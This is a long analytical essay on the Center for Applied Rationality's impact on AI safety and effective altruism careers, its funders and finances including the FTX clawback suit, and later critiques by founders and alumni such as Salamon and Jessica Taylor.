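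CFAR had chosen all 29 partly because it thought it might have made a difference to them, but when it looked more closely, it ruled out 5 of the 27 it could assess. If the same proportion of the survey's 159 were ruled out, about 130 would be left.

The interviews were better designed than the survey. CFAR asked alumni what "counterfactual you" would be doing if they had never come across CFAR. People may politely say yes when asked whether an organization changed their lives, but this question gives them a reason to understate its effect, because saying they would have done valuable work anyway can make them look good. The interviewers also asked about other influences and pressed for specifics, such as what people had used a technique for if they called it useful. Each person then checked their two-page profile for accuracy.

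The staff read the profiles and considered separately how much each person was contributing and how much of that was due to CFAR. For someone at an effective altruist organisation, they asked how central and how replaceable the person was, and how large a donation would have made up for not having them. If the answer was $300,000 and the staff thought CFAR was 20% responsible, CFAR's contribution would be worth about $60,000. CFAR did not expect precise answers, and found it harder to estimate a person's total impact than to estimate CFAR's share of it.

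The staff judged that the increase in expected impact for 13 of the 22 was worth at least as much as a new hire at an effective altruist organisation. Their judgement involved some prediction, since CFAR had included 12 of the 22 mainly for work it expected them to do later. But four of those 12 already had a substantial record, and two more had new jobs or accomplishments by the time CFAR published.

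AI safety was more prominent here than in the survey. Twelve of the 22 qualified because of their work on it, nine of them in technical research. The other ten mostly helped the effective altruism community, for example at 80,000 Hours or by working on the relaunched LessWrong. But a high proportion of AI safety work was to be expected, because CFAR had looked for work related to existential risk.

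Several alumni said CFAR had helped them think more strategically, for instance by looking for a way to change careers while keeping what they liked about the old one. Others had become calmer about existential risk. They could distinguish between what was likely to happen with AI, how people around them talked about it, and why they wanted to work on it. Some had simply found a technique they used regularly, in one case to understand computer programs more deeply.

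### Recruits and people already on their way

All 12 people working on AI safety already knew of the subject before they first attended a CFAR programme. It was already a major focus for eight of them, some of whom had collaborated with MIRI on research. CFAR had recognised most of the 22 as especially promising when they arrived.

So CFAR did not introduce any of these 12 people to AI risk. It could still have recruited some of them by moving them from knowing about the problem to working on it. The most likely cases are the four for whom AI safety had not been a major focus. For the other eight, it seems more likely that CFAR got them there sooner or made them better at the work. The line between these groups is blurred, though, because people can care about a problem for years without working on it. Benya Fallenstein, whose case study CFAR reprinted from the earlier collection as a sample,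 had hesitated to join MIRI even after doing research with it.

CFAR's estimated effect depends heavily on how many people were real recruits. Suppose the four would never have entered the field without CFAR and each stays for 20 years, while the other eight each start one year sooner. AI safety gains 80 years of work from the four and 8 from the eight, for a total of 88. If only one of the four was a real recruit and the other three started a year early, the total drops to 31. Misjudging what one person would have done without CFAR changes the total by 19 years, more than the 8 years gained from all eight people who were already on their way.

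For four of the nine technical researchers, the most influential part of their involvement with CFAR was one of its special AI programmes, though these made up only about a ninth of the total. All four were among the 13 people with the largest gains. The programmes chose people who were already interested, so this too looks more like helping people commit than finding new people.

Surveys of effective altruists also suggest that CFAR rarely gave people their first contact with the ideas. In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford, Reese and colleagues asked 813 members of the movement where they had first heard of it. LessWrong was named by 255 of them. Only three wrote in CFAR, far fewer than the 45 who had donated to it. The survey team warned that LessWrong readers were probably overrepresented because the site had shared the survey, but that should also have made CFAR's alumni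 easier to reach.

Survey respondents could have recorded CFAR's influence under other answers. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, personal contact was the most common way people had first heard of effective altruism, at 16%. In its *EA Survey 2020*, 38.7% of respondents named personal contacts among the biggest influences on their ability to do good. Someone who heard about effective altruism from her roommate at a CFAR workshop might well tick "personal contact" and never mention CFAR.

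### Objections to the count

CFAR acknowledged much of what its method could get wrong. Staff might overrate someone whose best work was expected to come later, or underrate someone whose view of the world differed from theirs. They found it easier to claim credit for a change of job than for better work in the same one. For instance, the 2016 workshop for machine learning researchers aimed mainly to make them think more carefully about the effects of AI, and CFAR could not tell how far it had succeeded. The profiles contained private information and the kind of confidential judgements that hiring committees make, so outsiders could not check them.

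The most serious gap is that CFAR counted only improvements. It acknowledged that it might have led some alumni away from valuable work, and that its interviews would tend to miss them. The survey also had no category for a decrease in expected impact, so CFAR did not subtract any such alumni from its total of 159.

CFAR could also have underestimated its impact. Before attending a workshop, one person it interviewed had benefited from people in the rationalist and effective altruist communities who encouraged them to think more strategically. If CFAR had helped create that culture, it also deserved some credit for benefits to people who never took a workshop.

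A LessWrong reader commented on the *CFAR 2017 Retrospective* that its list of limitations left out the notorious unreliability of self-reports, and suspected that CFAR trusted the numbers too much. The criticism was fair. CFAR mentioned that many people had not answered or had written little, but not that the answers might be wrong, even though they came from alumni who liked CFAR and were telling it whether it had helped them.

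*No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* makes a related point. To answer the survey, alumni had to remember their plans from before the workshop and construct a story about what had changed them, which is less reliable than reporting how things are now. CFAR had also invented the IEI, so nobody could use it to compare a workshop with anything else. The piece says that 18% of participants "surveyed" had an IEI, when the figure was 18% of all alumni, but the mistake does not affect the argument.

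In reply, Keys explained why the usual psychological measures had not helped CFAR much in improving its workshops. The results were too noisy to judge a single workshop, arrived months later, and did not show which class to change. The IEI has the same problems to a greater degree, because a career takes longer to change than a personality score. Keys thought no single measure of rationality was good enough and that CFAR had to rely on a mixture. That is reasonable, but it leaves the staff a lot of freedom to choose which measures to believe.

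On the Effective Altruism Forum, Salamon had recommended donations to CFAR as a way to relieve the shortage of talent in AI safety. A reader asked her whether the 22 profiles meant that donors could expect as many such people the next year. The 22 came from everyone CFAR had taught up to the middle of 2017, so donors could not expect that many from a single year. At the same rate, the 275 new alumni of 2017 would produce about seven. The true number might be higher, since CFAR had approached only 29 people.

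For the profiles, CFAR's staff seem to have used their overall judgement, rather than a fixed threshold, to decide whether CFAR had "affected" someone, although they excluded five people. CFAR's Impact Report gives it two aims, to train people in rationality and to have some of them work on the most important problems, so CFAR could value an AI career both for its own sake and as a sign that its teaching worked. But an AI career is poor evidence of good teaching if the person was already planning one before they came to CFAR.

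### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

A survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020 offers a partial outside check. Eli Rose, who ran it with his colleague Claire Zabel, wanted to know what had helped promising people get into "longtermist priority work". The term covers work that Open Philanthropy thought especially important for the long-run future, mainly on AI risk, biosecurity and building the effective altruism community.

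CFAR was one of several organisations that commented on the survey's design, but it did not choose the respondents or interpret their answers. Open Philanthropy asked advisers in each field to recommend people with especially valuable careers ahead of them. The suggested bar was that an adviser would give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being shut out of the field. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people and 217 replied, a very high rate for a questionnaire that took about three hours. Each respondent could take $200 or have it sent to a charity.

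The survey began with open questions. Respondents wrote down anything since their early teens that had made them likely to do more good than their peers, then chose the four most important factors. Many named something like a supportive family or an altruistic temperament. They later saw a list of 34 organisations, works and discussion forums and rated how much each had helped or hindered them. "Slightly helped" was worth one point, "helped" three and "helped a lot" ten, with the same numbers subtracted for the corresponding levels of hindrance.

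With every respondent counted equally, CFAR came fourth among the organisations, people, works and forums named in answers to the open question. But according to Open Philanthropy, fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents listed it, or about 7% at most. The answers varied so widely that a small number of people could put an organisation near the top.

Rose looked across several measures and put CFAR in a second tier with OpenAI and LessWrong. These did as well as anything in the first tier on some measures and much worse on others. The first tier included 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and the writings of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Peter Singer. Rose attributed CFAR's place to its main workshops and its support for AIRCS and the AI summer fellowships. When a respondent named one of the joint programmes, Open Philanthropy gave half the credit to CFAR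 and half to MIRI, as Salamon had recommended.

This is decent evidence that CFAR mattered to some people whom its main institutional funder thought important. The number who put it among their top four is close to the 13 whom CFAR's staff had judged worth at least a new hire. The two groups may not overlap much, because Open Philanthropy was looking for people whose prospects it had come to rate more highly since mid-2017. But both investigations found a strong effect on a small number of people.

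Like CFAR's profiles, the survey consisted mostly of success stories. Anyone the rationalist community had driven away entirely was unlikely to be in it. For all but a few of the 34 influences, fewer than 10% of the points were negative, so those who stayed felt helped far more often than hindered. Influences connected with the rationalist community drew negative reactions more often than the others, though some of them scored well. Open Philanthropy did not publish a ranking on this question, so CFAR's position is not public.

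Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scores on each measure of impact, because it worried that readers would think worse of the low scorers than the evidence justified. Where CFAR is missing from a top ten, the public therefore cannot see how far below it CFAR scored. Open Philanthropy also withheld the weight it gave each respondent, which was based on the expected value of their career. The weights matter because an organisation that helped two exceptional people could be worth more than one that helped ten ordinary ones.

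The dates also limit the comparison. Rose thought most of the influences people reported occurred between 2015 and 2018. AIRCS started only in 2018, so the survey probably missed much of whatever it achieved. Open Philanthropy also let CFAR use the questionnaire to help evaluate its own work, but left those answers out of the published results because the people CFAR was interested in did not necessarily meet the same standard.

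## What funders paid for and why the largest one left

Open Philanthropy had stopped funding CFAR's general work before it ran its survey in the autumn of 2020. It had given CFAR about $500,000 a year for four years, more than participants paid in fees. CFAR depended on such funding because the programmes it thought did most for AI safety were free to attend.

### Fees, gifts and grants

ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, publishes figures from CFAR's tax filings on its *Center for Applied Rationality* page. The table shows them in thousands of dollars.

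| Year | Programme fees | Gifts and grants | Fees as share of income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 215 | 346 | 38% | 644 |
| 2014 | 84 | 858 | 9% | 818 |
| 2015 | 244 | 661 | 27% | 920 |
| 2016 | 252 | 1,725 | 13% | 1,312 |
| 2017 | 306 | 1,793 | 15% | 1,800 |
| 2018 | 140 | 3,719 | 4% | 2,330 |
| 2019 | 163 | 1,397 | 10% | 2,171 |

Fees grew by about two-fifths between 2013 and 2017, while gifts and grants grew fivefold. CFAR expanded mostly on other people's money.

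The 2014 figure of $84,000 looks wrong. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists nine main workshops that year, so the average would be about $9,300 a workshop, or the full fee of two or three participants. CFAR probably recorded some fees under another heading, and may have done so in other years too.

CFAR's filings also include income from LessWrong, SPARC and ESPR, which were legally part of CFAR but raised and managed their own money. The filings report $3.9 million for 2018, while CFAR's informal overview of its finances, which leaves those projects out, gives about $2.2 million. Half of the $2.2 million came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity founded by Andrew Critch. In 2019, grants made up 84% of income and workshops 16%.

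For years CFAR had almost no reserves. At the end of 2013 its net assets were $3,727, enough to cover about two days' spending. Two years later, after a poor winter fundraiser, they were $121,177, enough for about seven weeks.

### Why the AI programmes needed donors

In its 2013 fundraising post, CFAR told donors that its workshops made a profit, so donations did not subsidise the people who attended. Donations paid for free programmes such as SPARC and for the basic operations that workshop profits could not cover.

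The AI programmes made this gap much larger. Pete Michaud, CFAR's executive director, explained in a fundraising appeal (CFAR, 2017) that special programmes usually had to be free to attract very able people whether or not they could pay. A mainline workshop made a profit of about $30,000 before staff salaries if CFAR limited scholarships. Michaud expected salaries to be $640,000 in 2018, so CFAR would have needed about 21 mainline workshops a year just to pay its staff.

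CFAR would have struggled to fill that many. Earlier in 2017 it had tried to run six workshops in a row and filled only five. Michaud called finding participants "Actually Hard", but said it was much easier for free programmes.

For 2018 he proposed only two mainline workshops and about 24 special programmes, including seven workshops on AI safety strategy, a summer fellowship and nine advanced workshops for alumni. He expected to pay for them like this:

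$400,000 (institutional grant) + $60,000 (workshop profits) + $740,000 (individual donors) = $1.2 million

If individuals gave nothing, CFAR would run nine mainline workshops and use the profit of about $270,000 to help pay for roughly 11 special programmes. Donors were therefore paying for CFAR to run fewer mainline workshops and more programmes aimed at AI safety. They gave $759,829, slightly more than Michaud had asked for.

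Michaud's case for the change was too optimistic. He predicted that the plan would increase CFAR's impact by 275%, but his own sums gave 2.75 times the impact of 2017, an increase of 175%. He also assumed that every special programme would have about 3.3 times the effect of a mainline workshop. CFAR had estimated that ratio for its AI programmes, and only eight of the 24 special programmes were of a kind that estimate covered. Michaud acknowledged that the seventh strategy workshop might attract weaker candidates than the first, and suggested that sceptics reduce his estimate by about a fifth.

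The plan also depended on buying a venue. In 2017 a supporter wrote in *The Story CFAR* that renting space had cost about $500,000 the previous year, while a permanent venue would cost at most $10,000 a month. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave $800,000 toward the down payment on the house in Bodega Bay.

### The grant of 2016

Open Philanthropy recommended its first general grant to CFAR, $1,035,000 over two years, in July 2016, five months before Salamon announced the new mission. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted recruits for effective altruism, while CFAR particularly wanted to find people to work on AI risk. These aims overlapped because AI risk was one of Open Philanthropy's priorities, but it would also have counted it as a success if someone became a scientist or entrepreneur and did a lot of good. One of its three examples of CFAR's success was Wave, a company that made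 it cheaper to send money abroad. Wave's founder said CFAR had influenced the company's success.

Open Philanthropy thought CFAR's management and operations were below the standard it normally expected. It saw only limited improvement over the previous two years, with the possible exception of the first MSFP. It made the grant anyway because it shared CFAR's goals, believed CFAR had already brought talented people into important work, and thought money would help fix the weaknesses.

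Most of the grant, about $720,000 or 70%, was therefore for improvements to the organisation itself, such as higher salaries, an executive assistant, someone to run operations, and outside accountants. CFAR also wanted its senior staff to spend less time on sales. Only $100,000 was for workshop scholarships. Salamon's salary rose from $42,000 in 2015 to $57,000 in 2017, which was still modest for the head of a Bay Area organisation.

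Open Philanthropy wanted more people with experience in AI or machine learning to work on AI risk. It worried that CFAR would mainly attract people without that experience, and was very uncertain how much they would contribute. The worry was reasonable, because although Jessica Taylor had a background in machine learning, Scott Garrabrant came from combinatorics and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen from logic. The latter two suited MIRI's mathematical research, so whether their background was a problem depended on how valuable that research was.

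Open Philanthropy's second doubt was about the value of helping MIRI find researchers. When it decided on the grant, it guessed that this help might be quite valuable. By the time it published its reasons, it had evaluated MIRI and had a "substantially lower estimate", though it was still quite unsure. It therefore placed less value on MSFP, another of its three examples of CFAR's success, even though the programme had found researchers for MIRI. Anyone who thinks MIRI's research was important will value those recruits much more highly.

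Open Philanthropy wanted to see CFAR better managed and its alumni doing important work by the end of the first year. It asked CFAR to publish measures of its impact, especially significant changes in alumni's plans, and to improve its accounts, financial reports and fundraising. It also planned to ask whether groups working on AI risk had found staff or donors through CFAR, and whether scholarship recipients would have come without the scholarships.

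The answer to the last question would show whether a scholarship had brought someone to a workshop, but not whether the workshop had changed their career. CFAR's 2017 case studies and Impact Report dealt with careers more directly.

### The renewal and the exit

Open Philanthropy renewed its support in January 2018, a month after CFAR published the Impact Report. The new grant was $1,000,000 over two years, or $100,000 a year more than Michaud had budgeted. Open Philanthropy wrote on its renewal page, *Center for Applied Rationality*, that CFAR had "largely met its milestones for organizational improvement". Open Philanthropy would now judge CFAR mainly on whether it provided adequate evidence that its programmes improved people's careers.

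In February 2020, after that grant ended, Open Philanthropy gave CFAR a final $375,000, which it called an "exit grant" that would provide about a year of operating support. CFAR expected to spend about $115,000 a month, so the grant alone would have lasted just over three months. It could support a full year only if CFAR also used its other money. At the end of 2019, CFAR estimated that its cash, expected grants and payments due from MIRI would last about 12 months. It was looking for new funders to avoid major cuts.

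Open Philanthropy did not explain on the grant page why it was ending its general support for CFAR. CFAR told its donors only that the funder had decided not to continue that support "at this time", so any explanation of the decision is inference.

Open Philanthropy most likely left because CFAR had not provided enough evidence of improved careers, which Open Philanthropy had said it would use to judge the 2018 grant. CFAR does not seem to have published a second impact report after 2017, though it may have shown its funder evidence in private. Nick Beckstead handled the 2016 and 2018 grants, but Claire Zabel handled the exit, and she may have weighed similar evidence differently.

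Open Philanthropy probably didn't stop funding CFAR for lack of money. Its co-founder Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* that it recommended more than $200 million in grants in 2020. CFAR's usual $500,000 would have been about 0.25% of that. The lower estimate of MIRI's recruits may have contributed to the decision, but it dated from 2016, and Open Philanthropy had renewed its support since.

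Zabel and Rose found later in 2020 that CFAR had helped some of the people Open Philanthropy most wanted in the field, but most of the influences in their survey dated from 2015 to 2018. A funder could reasonably have left believing that the workshops had been valuable but doubting that they still were. Another funder had published those doubts in 2019.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's doubts

In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants on behalf of effective altruist donors, gave CFAR $150,000. Oliver Habryka explained the grant in EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019). He disclosed that he was technically a CFAR employee because he ran LessWrong, that he worked in the same building as CFAR's staff, and that this made him slightly hesitant to criticise individuals.

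Habryka thought the introductory workshops had done good in three ways. They had spread shared standards of reasoning through the effective altruist and rationalist communities; his main example was double crux. They had made some people already working on existential risk much more effective. They had also recruited people, by which he meant helping passive members of those communities form strong friendships with people who worked on existential risk. The evidence on CFAR's alumni fits this account of recruitment better than one in which the workshops introduced strangers to existential risk.

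He cared most about the first of these. The arguments for AI risk are hard to test by experiment, so he thought they could gain support only among people able to follow and criticise long chains of reasoning. He believed shared standards might account for most of the two communities' value. If he was right, Open Philanthropy's question about changed careers missed much of what the workshops had achieved. But it is very hard to check whether a community reasons better because of CFAR, and CFAR's own survey had found little evidence that individual participants did.

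Habryka was less confident about the future. He wrote that all the founding staff except Salamon had left, as had many other early staff. After talking to Salamon, he was no longer sure she had become less involved. The remaining staff did not seem excited about the introductory workshops or interested in running more. He thought the original staff had conveyed a concern for truth through their conversations and example, while their successors cared more about personal productivity.

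Habryka recommended the grant largely because CFAR might otherwise have had to lay off many of its staff. CFAR had skipped its 2018 fundraiser after mishandling a misconduct case, and the grant would keep it running until the fund's next round. Habryka also liked AIRCS, the workshops for programmers, but expected MIRI to pay for them anyway, so he thought an extra donation would make more difference to the mainline workshops. Michaud had argued nearly the opposite in 2017, when he asked donors to pay for AI programmes, but by 2019 MIRI was covering much of that cost.

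The fund recommended another $150,000 that August, but a private donor made the same grant first. EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019) lists CFAR among the applicants who found the money elsewhere.

### Who filled the gap

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on existential risk, gave CFAR $110,000 in August 2019 and $150,000 that November. CFAR planned to ask it for $225,000 a year from 2020, which would have replaced less than half of Open Philanthropy's support. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Center for Applied Rationality* puts the fund's total at more than $1.6 million by June 2022. Some of that may have been for LessWrong, so the total does not show that the fund valued the workshops more than Open Philanthropy did. The fund does not seem to have published reasons for its grants as detailed as the other two funders'.

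Individual donors did not replace the money either. CFAR's fundraiser in the winter of 2019 raised $225,552, slightly above its $200,000 target but far below the $650,000 it had hoped for at best. Donors had given more than three times as much in 2017, though some of them may have done so because they wanted CFAR to have a house.

Then the pandemic stopped the large gatherings, which reduced CFAR's need for workshop money within weeks of the exit grant. So it is hard to tell how losing its main funder would, on its own, have affected the workshops.

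### Separate grants for school students

Open Philanthropy continued to support SPARC, so it had not rejected everything connected with CFAR. The table lists all the Open Philanthropy grants to CFAR mentioned here.

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | SPARC, for two years | $304,000 |
| July 2016 | General support, for two years, including $120,000 for EuroSPARC | $1,035,000 |
| May 2017 | ESPR | $340,000 |
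| January 2018 | General support, for two years | $1,000,000 |
| January 2018 | SPARC and related activities, for two years | $560,000 |
| February 2020 | Exit grant | $375,000 |
| 2022 | SPARC, for two years | $700,000 |

About $2 million of this $4.3 million was for the school programmes, including EuroSPARC. SPARC also received about $30,000 a year from the Future of Life Institute in 2016 and 2017.

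On its *Center for Applied Rationality* page about the first SPARC grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that a full-time logistics manager would free Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt for other work it considered important. SPARC had no full-time staff, and the two were spending time on its logistics and fundraising. This reason for the grant had little to do with recruiting students. Open Philanthropy's main reservation was that CFAR would supervise the new manager.

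The school programmes cost a lot per student. EuroSPARC's $120,000 was for about 20 students over eight days, or about $6,000 each, though some of it was a reserve for unexpected costs.

### The FTX claim

CFAR's largest later donations had little to do with workshops. In 2022 it received several million dollars from companies connected with FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November. On May 13, 2024, FTX sued in the Delaware bankruptcy court to recover the money (docket in PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*, 2024). FTX relied partly on a section of US bankruptcy law that lets a bankrupt company recover certain payments it made in the two years before it failed.

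The court filings describe a $2 million grant in March 2022 and 14 more transfers totalling $2.9 million by October, according to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*, which relied on Guardian reporting. FTX also claimed that a further $1 million, paid as a deposit on the Rose Garden Inn in Berkeley, was a loan that nobody had repaid. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. Habryka confirmed on the Effective Altruism Forum that all the money had arrived in 2022. A commenter there pointed out that Effective Ventures, a group of effective altruist charities, had paid the FTX estate as much as it had received from FTX that year.

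CFAR asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the money had never belonged to the bankrupt estate, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Donation Clawback Lawsuit Must Be Tossed, Nonprofit Says*. The press coverage does not make clear how the case ended.

The other defendants included the company that owned the inn and Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organisation, which ran LessWrong and was legally part of CFAR. CFAR's programme income in 2022 was $27,480, about what seven people would once have paid in total to attend a workshop. The FTX money makes CFAR's accounts look much larger, but it should not count as spending on the workshops as a route into AI safety.

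### What a new hire cost

The tax filings do allow a rough estimate of what the earlier workshops cost for each important career. CFAR spent $5,498,026 from 2012 to 2017. Its staff judged that they had increased the expected impact of 13 of the alumni they interviewed by at least as much as a new hire at an effective altruist organisation would add. That gives:

$5,498,026 ÷ 13 ≈ $423,000

This figure is best read as a rough upper bound. It divides all the spending among 13 people, although the money also paid for teaching hundreds of others and for some of SPARC. CFAR had approached only 29 alumni for interviews, so it may have missed people who deserved to be on the list. CFAR also chose the 13 in July 2017, while the spending covers the whole year. Subtracting the roughly $1.1 million that participants paid in fees leaves a cost to donors and funders of about $337,000 for each of the 13.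 Dividing the full amount by all 159 alumni whose impact CFAR thought it had increased gives about $35,000 each, but many of those increases were much smaller.

The true cost could still be higher. The filings leave out unpaid volunteer time and most of what the Singularity Institute spent on the early camps. The number 13 also depends on CFAR's judgement of its own influence. If only half of those increases were due to CFAR, the cost per increase doubles to about $846,000.

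The people in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey were supposed to be worth at least a $150,000 donation each. CFAR's cost per hire was two or three times that minimum, which could be a good price for an exceptional researcher but a poor one for someone who barely qualified. At the average of $423,000 per hire, Open Philanthropy's $500,000 a year would have paid for little more than one hire a year, if the workshops still worked as well as they had under the staff who had since left.

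## How founders, participants and critics later judged the workshops

Several of CFAR's later critics had helped build it or had been among the successes it cited. Anna Salamon, its first executive director, changed her mind about much of her approach around 2020. Jessica Taylor and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whose careers CFAR had presented in 2017 as evidence of its impact, both later described harmful effects. When the workshops started again, Duncan Sabien, who had run the curriculum, warned his friends and family not to attend.

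### Salamon's explanation

In *Comment reply*, Salamon (2022) tried to explain why CFAR had made less progress than she had hoped toward an art of rationality that helps people with hard problems such as AI risk. She called the post "personal guesswork", said that almost every sentence deserved a hedge, and warned that others from CFAR saw things differently. She still thought the old workshops had given many people real value, directly and through the friends and collaborators they met there.

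Her main guess was that CFAR had the same problem as nearly every self-help group since the 1960s. Students respond warmly to a teacher who makes them feel changed, but checking whether they can do something they couldn't before takes much longer and doesn't win the teacher any admiration.

A LessWrong reader called gjm asked Salamon what the trouble was and suggested some possibilities. She accepted two and added two of her own.

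One of gjm's suggestions was that people cannot easily tell which techniques for changing the mind work. Salamon had heard from several adults who had decided as children never to get angry, so as not to be like an angry parent, but had only lost touch with their anger. Adults make subtler mistakes of the same kind, which are hard to correct because people must judge the result with the mind they have changed.

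Salamon added that people often had mixed motives for using the techniques. Participants wanted to seem impressive or to please a teacher, and teachers wanted influence. An organisation might look for recruits with a certain kind of mind because it could predict their actions, and people who wanted to join would then try to seem like they had that kind of mind. People working alone could have mixed motives too. Salamon had met many people who wanted help convincing themselves of things they thought they already knew.

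Salamon gave the most space to her other suggestion, that CFAR had no good outside test of its methods. Yudkowsky had once argued that teachers of rationality should also do some other difficult work, and that nobody should respect them more for their teaching than for that work. CFAR mostly kept a class if the staff believed in it, the students liked it, and the staff liked how the students seemed to change. Salamon wished the staff had asked more often whether a class helped anyone solve a problem in the outside world.

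She had expected the participants' own goals to provide that test. But many wanted to do well in graduate school or get better at public speaking, which depend partly on impressing others. A technique can help people do that without making their beliefs more accurate. Mathematics and programming are stricter tests, because an author's confidence can't make a faulty program work.

The remaining suggestion, also from gjm, was that every cause tends to become a cult. Salamon agreed and described one way this can happen. A group comes to believe that certain people can fix others' psychological "bugs", and that anything that hinders the cause is probably a bug. People with power over someone's job then have a reason to interfere with that person's mind. She still did not think rationalists should have stuck to conventional opinions, because she thought universities and middle-class American culture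 also discouraged free thinking.

The lack of an outside test seems the most important of the four, because good tests would have exposed some of the other problems. It also fits CFAR's record, since the 2015 study relied mainly on participants' self-ratings and CFAR abandoned the one measure it had built for strategic usefulness. A reader of Salamon's post had once hoped that CFAR would invent "rationality trials", challenges that are hard to game and resemble real situations. Such tests are difficult to design, but CFAR had nearly a decade to work on them.

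### How recruitment shaped the teaching

Salamon had hoped that caring about AI safety would keep the teaching honest, since people who wanted humanity to survive would want methods that worked. She came to think it had often done the opposite. It could take years to learn whether a technique had helped with AI safety, but staff could see fairly quickly whether it had made someone consider a career in the field or defer to MIRI, so they learned to produce those results.

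In 2016 she promised that CFAR would improve people's thinking without pushing its own conclusions on them. According to *Comment reply*, she meant it, but she often chose techniques based on whether people came to look like future helpers with AI risk "as I see it".

Salamon's main example was Internal Double Crux, the technique that CFAR had credited in 2017 with a surprising amount of its impact. She had led many people through an exercise of about 90 minutes in which they debated with themselves whether AI risk was real. One side spoke for what they expected in their gut to happen, and the other for what they believed in the abstract, until they reached a view both sides could accept. She had based this partly on how mathematicians read a textbook. They check that a proof is correct, then keep questioning it until they see why the theorem has to be true.

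She featured the exercise prominently in the AIRCS workshops and the summer fellowships, largely because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. In hindsight, she thought the side that was better with words had often overpowered the other, even when it was wrong. A man she calls Bob had burned out doing AI safety work and was worried about trying again. After a session with her, he was happy and no longer very worried. He went back to the work and burned out badly about a year later.

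Bob might have gone back without the session, but Salamon said she had a number of similar stories, and she had little reason to exaggerate the faults of her own invention. Her account means that CFAR could not treat the new careers of people the exercise persuaded as a sign that they were reasoning better. Those people may still have been right about AI, since a bad method can lead to a true belief.

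She described similar problems in how she ran AIRCS. MIRI kept much of its research secret, so participants could not judge it directly, and she wanted them to judge it by how well the staff seemed to think. She therefore avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks. Like Arthur, who held back his doubts at AIRCS, she often kept quiet about her views when they might sound foolish or conflicted with MIRI's. She also chose some classes because they would make the staff look competent.

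Recruitment did not distort all of CFAR's work. Salamon thought the programmes that helped MIRI's researchers had given CFAR some of the honest feedback it lacked elsewhere. A class on using Focusing for research was worth including because it sometimes led to progress on a real problem. She later recalled that the Haskell programmer Kmett had a small breakthrough in the class on something he had been stuck on for a while.

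The lawyer who objected to CFAR's new mission in 2016 predicted that staff would be tempted to favour methods that supported their conclusion about AI. Salamon's examples largely confirm this, although some of the temptation must have existed before CFAR announced the mission.

### Whether the aim was realistic

One commenter who knew the European workshops agreed with many of Salamon's points, but worried that people would remember her post as explaining how CFAR had failed. The commenter thought CFAR had made quite a lot of progress and deserved credit for a workshop whose parts balanced one another.

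Balance matters in a curriculum because errors can cancel out, so improving one skill at a time can make people's decisions worse. The commenter's example combined the planning fallacy with hyperbolic discounting, the habit of undervaluing distant rewards. Suppose a project will take ten weeks and its reward is worth fifteen weeks of work. Someone who expects it to take six weeks and feels that the reward is worth nine will start it. If a class corrects only their planning, they will expect ten weeks of work for a reward that still feels worth nine, and they will turn down a worthwhile project.

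The same commenter blamed some of the trouble on CFAR's surroundings, arguing that people working on AI safety get even less feedback than people teaching rationality, and that the Bay Area rewards people who are good at persuasion. This adds to Salamon's explanation more than it contradicts it.

A former employee thought readers might wrongly conclude that CFAR had just been bad at its job or that the problems were easy to fix. The employee argued that CFAR had attempted something extremely ambitious and was very likely to fail in some way, and that there may have been too few suitable people for it to find. This is a reasonable defence of the overall result, since nobody else had produced such an art either. It is a weaker defence of the AIRCS workshops, because Salamon could have asked her ignorant questions however hard the larger task was.

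A college teacher wished that CFAR had designed a rationality course, with exercises and exams, for professors to use. According to the former employee, mass teaching was never the mission. Under Pete Michaud, CFAR set out to find or train people who could respond effectively to existential risk, particularly AI risk. It had made some attempt to reach a wider public. CFAR's fundraising post of December 2025 mentions a book by Julia Galef and contributions to university classes as results, but by then CFAR had no active programme of that kind.

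In the discussion, Salamon said one of CFAR's achievements was learning to run workshops where people often "wake up" and become more able to reflect and choose. She thought this lasted at least about four days and often, to a lesser extent, several months. One reader said the workshops had permanently increased their own sense of agency, but they would be surprised if this had happened to most participants.

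### Jessica Taylor's account

Taylor joined MIRI after her workshop in 2015 and worked there until 2017. In October 2021, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) compared that period with Zoe Curzi's account of Leverage Research, another organisation that combined psychological self-improvement with a plan to save the world. Taylor argued that most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR.

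Much of her first-hand account concerns MIRI. Researchers there were not supposed to ask one another about their projects. People discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, because they thought open discussion might make it come sooner. When she disagreed with the prevailing view that it was coming soon, they tried hard to change her mind.

Taylor's direct evidence about CFAR mostly concerns the social life around it. She and her friends spent much of their time "debugging", which meant using psychological techniques on one another's problems, and people with more standing tended to debug those with less. She once asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk, and he said yes. Salamon later told her that this had been some people's plan, but that staff usually accepted people who did not change themselves.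 Taylor thought most of the techniques were not bad in themselves, and that she had learned a lot from experimenting with her own mind.

In October 2017 she had a psychotic episode and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She had taken psychedelic drugs as part of an attempt to fix several deep problems at once. She wrote that at least three other people in the immediate social circle of MIRI and CFAR had gone into psychiatric institutions, and that at least one of them had worked at MIRI for a significant time. She acknowledged that some of these people had not worked for either organisation, which made it hard to hold the organisations responsible.

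Other parts of Taylor's account are second-hand. She had heard, for instance, that CFAR's staff mixed debugging with discussions of internal conflicts, so that when a colleague disagreed with a decision, the conversation might turn to what was wrong with that colleague.

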